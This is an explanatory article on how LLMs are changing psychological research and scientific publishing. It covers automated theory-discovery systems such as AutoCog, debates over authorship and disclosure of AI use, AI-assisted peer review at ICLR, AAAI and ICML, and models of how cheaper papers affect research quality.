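AutoCog, a working system, shows more exactly what people still decide. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it invents theories of decision-making and tests them on people recruited online. Princeton researchers led the project, and Schulz helped refine its theoretical framework. Younes Strittmatter had also worked on the critique of Centaur by Namazova and colleagues, and AutoCog follows that critique's advice by judging a theory on the behaviour it generates when run on its own.

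Participants see two fictitious products, each rated by several experts, and are told how reliable each expert is. They then choose the product they think is better. The researchers supplied this task, the limits on the experiments and programs that AutoCog could try, and two established theories to start from.

One of these seed theories, Take-the-Best, holds that people look at the most reliable expert first. If that expert prefers one product, they choose it and ignore everyone else. If the expert has no preference, they move on to the next one. The other, the weighted-additive theory, holds that people multiply each rating by the expert's reliability and add up the results. Suppose four experts have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Only the first approves of product A, and only the second and third approve of product B. Take-the-Best predicts A, because the most reliable expert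 prefers it. The weighted-additive theory predicts B, which scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 against 0.9 for A.

AutoCog used one LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in several roles. In each cycle, two agents defended different theories. Each proposed an experiment that its theory should predict better than the other theory, along with a statistic to measure the difference. A program simulated both theories on the proposed experiment to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart. AutoCog then recruited the participants, paid them 80 cents each for about eight minutes, and collected their choices.

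Another agent compared both theories with the results of every experiment so far and decided which one to revise or replace. A further agent wrote the new theory in English and as a Python program, and tried up to ten versions to reduce the error. There were five cycles of two experiments each, with 250 participants in total and about $200 in payments.

The winning theory raises each expert's reliability to a power before adding up the ratings. The power differs from person to person. Applied to products A and B, it gives these scores:

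| Power | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | B |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.650 | A, barely |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.136 | A |

At a power of 0, every expert counts equally. At 1, the theory is the same as the weighted-additive one, and at high powers the best expert outweighs the others, as in Take-the-Best. AutoCog therefore found a theory that contains both of its seeds.

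Jagadish and colleagues measured error as the average squared difference between the share of people who chose a product and the share the theory predicted. The best theory's error fell from 0.093 after one cycle to 0.0097 after five, which means its typical miss fell from about 30 percentage points to about 10. These figures somewhat overstate the theory's accuracy, because AutoCog had used the same experiments to select it. The improvement was more modest on an older study that AutoCog had not used, where the theory's error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted-additive theory and 0.076 for Take-the-Best. Two earlier projects that used LLMs to search for models had arrived at a similar theory.

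The more original result came from a second run, in which experts gave graded ratings instead of a yes or no. It started from Take-the-Best and tallying, which counts the experts on each side. AutoCog produced a theory of diminishing returns, in which the step from a rating of 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 4 to 5. The researchers then preregistered a study, publishing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

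The theory matched the choices of 50 new participants better than Take-the-Best, tallying or the weighted-additive theory did, on products chosen so that the theories' predictions differed. Another 100 participants preferred an advantage at the low end of the scale to an equal one at the high end 58% of the time. The theory also predicted that moving all the relevant ratings up the scale would weaken people's preferences, but they weakened by only three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. Diminishing returns are an old idea in the study of choice, as the researchers acknowledge, but none of the standard theories of this task predicts them.

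People had more to do with this discovery than the word "autonomous" suggests. The second run ended with two theories with the same error, 0.018. The researchers saw in the plots that one of them predicted nearly even odds for more than half of the product pairs, so they chose the other. They also designed the study that confirmed it.

AutoCog provides some evidence that an LLM can choose experiments well. In a test with simulated participants who simply repeated their previous answer, AutoCog found the right mechanism in all three runs when the LLM designed the experiments, and in none when a program designed them at random. Three runs is a small number, and choosing an experiment within a fixed task is much easier than choosing a research topic. AutoCog never had to decide whether product ratings were worth studying, so it does not test the system that Schulz's group imagined in PNAS.

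Other simulations bear on Bender's worry that LLMs will keep suggesting similar ideas. AutoCog usually identified familiar strategies within five cycles. When simulated participants used stranger strategies, such as opposing whatever most standard theories recommended, it needed 20 cycles to get close to their behaviour. Data could lead the LLM away from familiar ideas, but this took longer.

### Understanding the results

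AutoCog's theories come with an explanation that a psychologist can read. Centaur has only its billions of parameters, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it therefore models behaviour without cognition. On this view, a system that predicts what people choose but proposes no mechanism is not progress towards a theory of the mind. This is very close to Botvinick and Gershman's objection to prediction without human understanding. However, Centaur's developers did try to gain some understanding from their model.

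Binz and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. They asked DeepSeek-R1, an LLM trained to reason at length, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. As a formal model, this explanation did better than the three theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

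The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was supported by a more reliable expert, like product A in the example above. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules. The revised model fitted the data about as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

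Here researchers used an opaque model to find where their explanation was wrong, and then fixed it. The case was favourable because each choice involved only eight ratings and the answer combined two rules psychologists already knew.

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut result from Auto-Psych, a separate system they built that also runs its own online experiments. In one set of experiments, people saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. Most people think HTTHHHTH looks more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

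Auto-Psych's best model predicted these judgments much better than the theories it started from. Roughly, in this model, each person has an ideal rate of switching between heads and tails, and dislikes long streaks and unequal totals. But the full model has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each participant, whereas the most complex starting theory had seven in all. Prystawski and colleagues tried removing parts of their models and found that much of the complexity was necessary for a good fit. Perhaps people's sense of randomness is that complicated. In that case, a psychologist can grasp the outline of the best theory but will struggle to say why it makes a particular prediction.

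AutoCog checks whether each Python program runs and how well it predicts the data, but Jagadish and colleagues note that it does not check whether the program faithfully implements the accompanying English description. A psychologist who reads only the description may therefore learn a different theory from the one that made the successful predictions.

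## Responsibility, peer review and rules: where the authors agreed

The four groups agree that people are responsible for research, however much of it an LLM does. Schulz's group says authors must meet scientific standards whether or not they used a model. Marelli's group holds individual authors responsible for checking. Bender's group adds that an LLM cannot be a co-author because it cannot be accountable for what a paper contains. Botvinick and Gershman would reserve key decisions for human scientists so that accountability stays with them.

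Binz and colleagues write in their conclusion that all parties also stressed scientific integrity and the social nature of science. All of them do defend integrity, but the social nature of science is mainly a theme of Bender's group, and Schulz's group says little about it.

### No new rules, for opposite reasons

Schulz's group sees no need for new rules, and Bender's group sees no need for new prohibitions. The two groups are the furthest apart in the debate, and although they seem to agree here, they interpret the existing rules differently. Schulz's group thinks the rules already allow LLMs, provided that authors check and acknowledge what they use, while Bender's group thinks they already forbid every ill-advised use. Bender's group argues that a reviewer who has an LLM write the review gives up a duty to colleagues, and that an author who has one write the first draft conflicts with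 the ban on plagiarism, because nobody can tell where the model's wording came from.

GPT-4 wrote the first draft of the perspective by Schulz's group. So if Bender's group is right, the article breaches the norms that both groups want to rely on. Bender's group doesn't mention that draft, and Schulz's group doesn't answer the charge.

Calling every such case plagiarism seems too strong. An author who can't trace a sentence can't rule out plagiarism, but hasn't necessarily committed it. Marelli's group starts from the same fact and concludes only that readers deserve a warning. Still, "follow the existing norms" is an unclear instruction if two groups of careful scientists read the norms this differently.

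Funders also differ on how much AI help they allow. NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, won't consider grant applications with sections "substantially developed by AI", because it doesn't regard them as the applicant's original ideas. An applicant who worked as Schulz's group did would be taking a risk. The British funders behind Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, let applicants use AI even to develop hypotheses, but forbid them to generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". They would probably allow a draft made from a group's own meeting notes and then revised.

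Marelli's group prefers principles to strict regulation, partly because it expects researchers would use LLMs secretly despite a ban. Botvinick and Gershman want "firm and restrictive" boundaries around AI's role in science. They are mainly concerned with who chooses the problems and judges the explanations, so their limits could still allow researchers to draft papers with LLMs.

One agreement that Schulz's group claims in its response rests on a wrong attribution. The group quotes Marelli's group as writing that "we should not blindly trust or rely on LLMs", but that sentence is from the perspective by Schulz's own group. The 2023 preprint by Binz and colleagues has the same error. Marelli's group, which asks for "healthy skepticism", would presumably accept the sentence anyway. The same passage in the response credits Bender's group with the view that collaboration means going over outputs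 many times. Bender's group actually wrote that writing a manuscript is an iterative process, which it contrasted with generating one automatically.

### Authorship and disclosure

Institutions have largely adopted the shared position on authorship. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. According to a summary by Journal Metrics, the section bars AI tools from being listed as authors and requires authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper.

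Disclosure has proved harder. Marelli's group wants authors to report their use of LLMs, with the prompts where feasible, in the methods section or a separate statement. It also suggests using CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles that journals use to record who designed a study, analysed the data or wrote the draft. Journals could then list an LLM under drafting without naming it as an author. If PNAS had done this for the article itself, the contribution notes would have listed GPT-4 alongside Schulz.

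Schulz's group also wants authors to acknowledge LLMs, "just as we would do for any other tool", although it thinks LLMs are less like tools than like assistants. All three groups that discuss LLM use in detail therefore agree that authors should be honest about it.

Few authors have followed this advice. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, which mostly required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed AI use.

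Some authors may not know what to write in an AI disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) covers 65 computer science conferences, of which 35 had disclosure policies. Most of these policies borrowed from four large professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure should contain. Conferences also differ on what authors must disclose. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if their authors used LLMs extensively and didn't disclose it. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, told authors in 2025 that they need not declare an LLM used only for writing, editing or formatting.

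*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that a bare statement of AI use may also make readers think less of a researcher before they learn how carefully the researcher checked the output. Marelli's group anticipated part of this problem when it worried about stigma for non-native speakers. But its list of things to disclose omits how authors checked the model's output, which it should probably include.

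Marelli's group wants scientists to train students and each other to be sceptical of LLMs. Binz told Helmholtz Munich that students should learn how the models work and how to use them responsibly. A 2025 survey cited in Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* found that 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

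### Open models

Disclosing a model's name helps little if the company has since changed the model, so Schulz's group recommends open models. When Yax and colleagues repeated their tests on commercial models, some scores had fallen significantly.

Another reason Marelli's group wants openness is to know whether a test was in a model's training data. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data, so researchers can download the model and repeat an experiment but may not have enough information to interpret the results.

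In late 2026, the best open models are Chinese and trail the leading commercial ones by some months. This gap hardly matters for many research tasks, and researchers who need reproducibility have good open models to choose from. But those who want the strongest model still have a reason to use a commercial one. Schulz has worked with both kinds, since Centaur is built on an open model and AutoCog ran on a commercial one.

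Binz said in the Helmholtz Munich interview that academia can't rely on big companies to build open models and needs the infrastructure to build its own. He thought the biggest challenge would be attracting and keeping people who can build them. A company that gives its models away can stop doing so, although labs would keep the versions they had already downloaded.

### Peer review

Schulz's group also expects LLMs to help with peer review, relying on a study by Liang and colleagues in which 308 researchers received GPT-4 feedback on their own papers. More than half of them (57.4%) rated GPT-4's comments as helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% thought that at least some human reviewers had given them less useful ones. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems because most researchers have received at least one useless review. Liang and colleagues also asked authors what helped them,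 which differs somewhat from what an editor needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

Manuscripts under review are usually confidential, so reviewers who paste them into a commercial chatbot may be breaching that confidentiality. Schulz's group would solve this with open models that run on the reviewer's own machine. That does not address the objection from Bender's group that reviewers owe colleagues a serious evaluation of their methods, reasoning and conclusions.

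AI conferences have since tried several ways of using LLMs without handing over this duty. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an LLM gave reviewers private feedback on reviews they had already written. It flagged vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered, and reviewers could ignore it. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in a randomly chosen control group. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. The 100 cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average benefit was smaller. The feedback had no significant effect on how many papers the conference accepted.

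This use seems compatible with what Bender's group wants, because a person still reads the paper and judges it. AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an LLM system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, finishing in less than a day for less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and the organisers didn't replace any human reviewers.

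In a voluntary survey, 54% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated them 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overstate minor issues. About half of the reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

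These are good results for an assistant, but they are opinions from people who chose to answer. Nobody yet knows whether the AI reviews improved AAAI's decisions. NeurIPS designed a stronger test for 2026. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work alone or with an LLM, and senior reviewers assess the reviews without knowing which were written with an LLM.

The rules on reviewing have also become more varied. In 2026 ICML, a third machine-learning conference, offered two policies. One banned LLMs from reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Under the second policy, reviewers could use models on their own machines or commercial subscriptions with suitable privacy terms, so running an open model locally is no longer the only way to keep submissions confidential.

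*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML found LLM use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers. The organisers think they may have caught only the most careless cases. Marelli's group had warned that bans would lead to secret use, and this happened at ICML even though no reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

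Research funders are stricter than the conferences. NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. The European Research Council (ERC, 2026) forbids reviewers to use it to summarise proposals, judge their merit or draft evaluations, but lets them use it to improve the language of their reports. Australia's medical research council (NHMRC, 2026) allows AI help with wording but not with scoring. The British funders forbid reviewers to enter applications into AI tools, but may process applications with secure AI tools themselves, as long as people make the funding decisions. Most of these rules protect both confidentiality and human judgement, so better local models alone would not make them obsolete.

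### When papers become cheap

Existing norms deal fairly well with dishonesty. When NIH listed ways in which AI use might become misconduct, most of its examples were old offences, such as inventing data, altering images or copying text. Schulz's and Bender's groups were both right that science already had rules against these. But the rules apply to one paper at a time. A scientist who submits ten honest, correct and shallow papers in a year breaks none of them, and other people still have to review all ten.

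Submission numbers and funding rules show signs of this pressure. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them. NIH now accepts no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, partly because people are generating more applications with AI. The limit applies whether or not the applicant used an LLM.

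In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for the effect of LLMs in 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with an LLM, then compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and by 60% on the social science archive SSRN.

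The increase was larger for scientists who were probably writing in a second language. It ranged from 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This supports the hope of Marelli's group that LLMs can reduce the disadvantage of non-native speakers.

Good prose also became a less reliable sign of good research. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Editors can no longer use polished writing as a quick sign of care, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that they will look at authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would undo some of the gains made by non-native speakers.

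The study gives less support to the fear that LLMs will narrow what scientists read. Adopters cited more books and somewhat more recent work, and they did not shift towards papers that were already highly cited.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that LLMs caused any of this. Their method can miss authors who edit the model's text heavily, and a scientist may start using an LLM because she already has several papers to finish. The data also end before much stronger models arrived, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect is today.

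In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to examine under what conditions publishing more papers would lower their quality. Carl Bergstrom, from Bender's group, is one of the authors. For the sake of argument, they accept the enthusiasts' assumptions that LLMs save time, cost almost nothing and add no errors, and ask what scientists would do with the time saved.

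The model comes from research on how animals forage. An animal picking berries should leave a bush once it could do better by moving to the next one, and it should leave sooner if the next bush is closer. In the model, a scientist spends a fixed time on discovery, learns how valuable a project is, and then drops it or develops it. Developing it takes some required work, such as making figures and formatting, and as much further polishing as she chooses, with diminishing returns. She tries to maximize her benefit per unit of time over many projects.

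If LLMs shorten discovery, scientists become choosier about which projects to publish, because starting again takes less time. They publish weaker projects too if LLMs instead shorten the required work. In both cases they polish each paper less, because that time is now better spent on the next project.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose all projects are equally valuable and b units of polishing capture a share 1 − e^(−b) of a project's value. If discovery and required work together take a fixed time T, the scientist chooses b to maximise (1 − e^(−b)) / (T + b), so the best b satisfies e^b = 1 + T + b. The table compares T = 2 with cases where an LLM doubles the speed of different parts of the work. Thoroughness is the share of each project's value that the scientist captures.

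| What the LLM speeds up | Fixed time | Polishing time | Thoroughness | Papers per 100 units of time | Total benefit per 100 units of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 | 78% | 29 | 22 |
| Fixed work | 1 | 1.15 | 68% | 47 | 32 |
| Polishing | 2 | 0.97 | 86% | 34 | 29 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 78% | 57 | 44 |

When only the fixed work gets faster, each paper becomes less thorough, although the scientist's total benefit still rises. Faster polishing makes each paper more thorough, which Duede and colleagues also prove for their general model. When everything speeds up equally, thoroughness stays the same because the scientist still faces the same choice.

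Duede and colleagues end by warning that LLMs push scientists "to do more, less well". In their model, this follows only if LLMs speed up the fixed work more than the polishing. That was plausible when LLMs mainly helped with drafting and formatting, but it is less obvious now, because an agent can run extra analyses or look for gaps in a proof.

The illustration also suggests that scientists may be able to stay thorough with little loss of benefit. When only the fixed work gets faster, a scientist who kept to the old standard of 78% would lose about 2% of her total benefit but publish 14% fewer papers. A university that counts papers would penalise her much more than her work deserves. Such incentives are fixed in the model, but universities and funders can change them without making any rule about LLMs.

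Duede and colleagues disclose their own AI use in nearly the detail Marelli's group asked for, but they leave out the prompts. They wrote the text themselves, with only spelling and grammar checks, which fits the view of Bender's group that scientists should do their own writing. Bergstrom used ChatGPT 5.5 to adjust the figures and help with formatting, and he and Kevin Gross asked ChatGPT and Gemini models to suggest strategies for the proofs. Eamon Duede checked the proofs with Claude Fable 5, and M. J. Crockett used no LLMs for her part. Bergstrom and his co-authors in PNAS had thought LLMs might be adequate for grammar, transcription and translation, and help with proof strategies goes well beyond those tasks.
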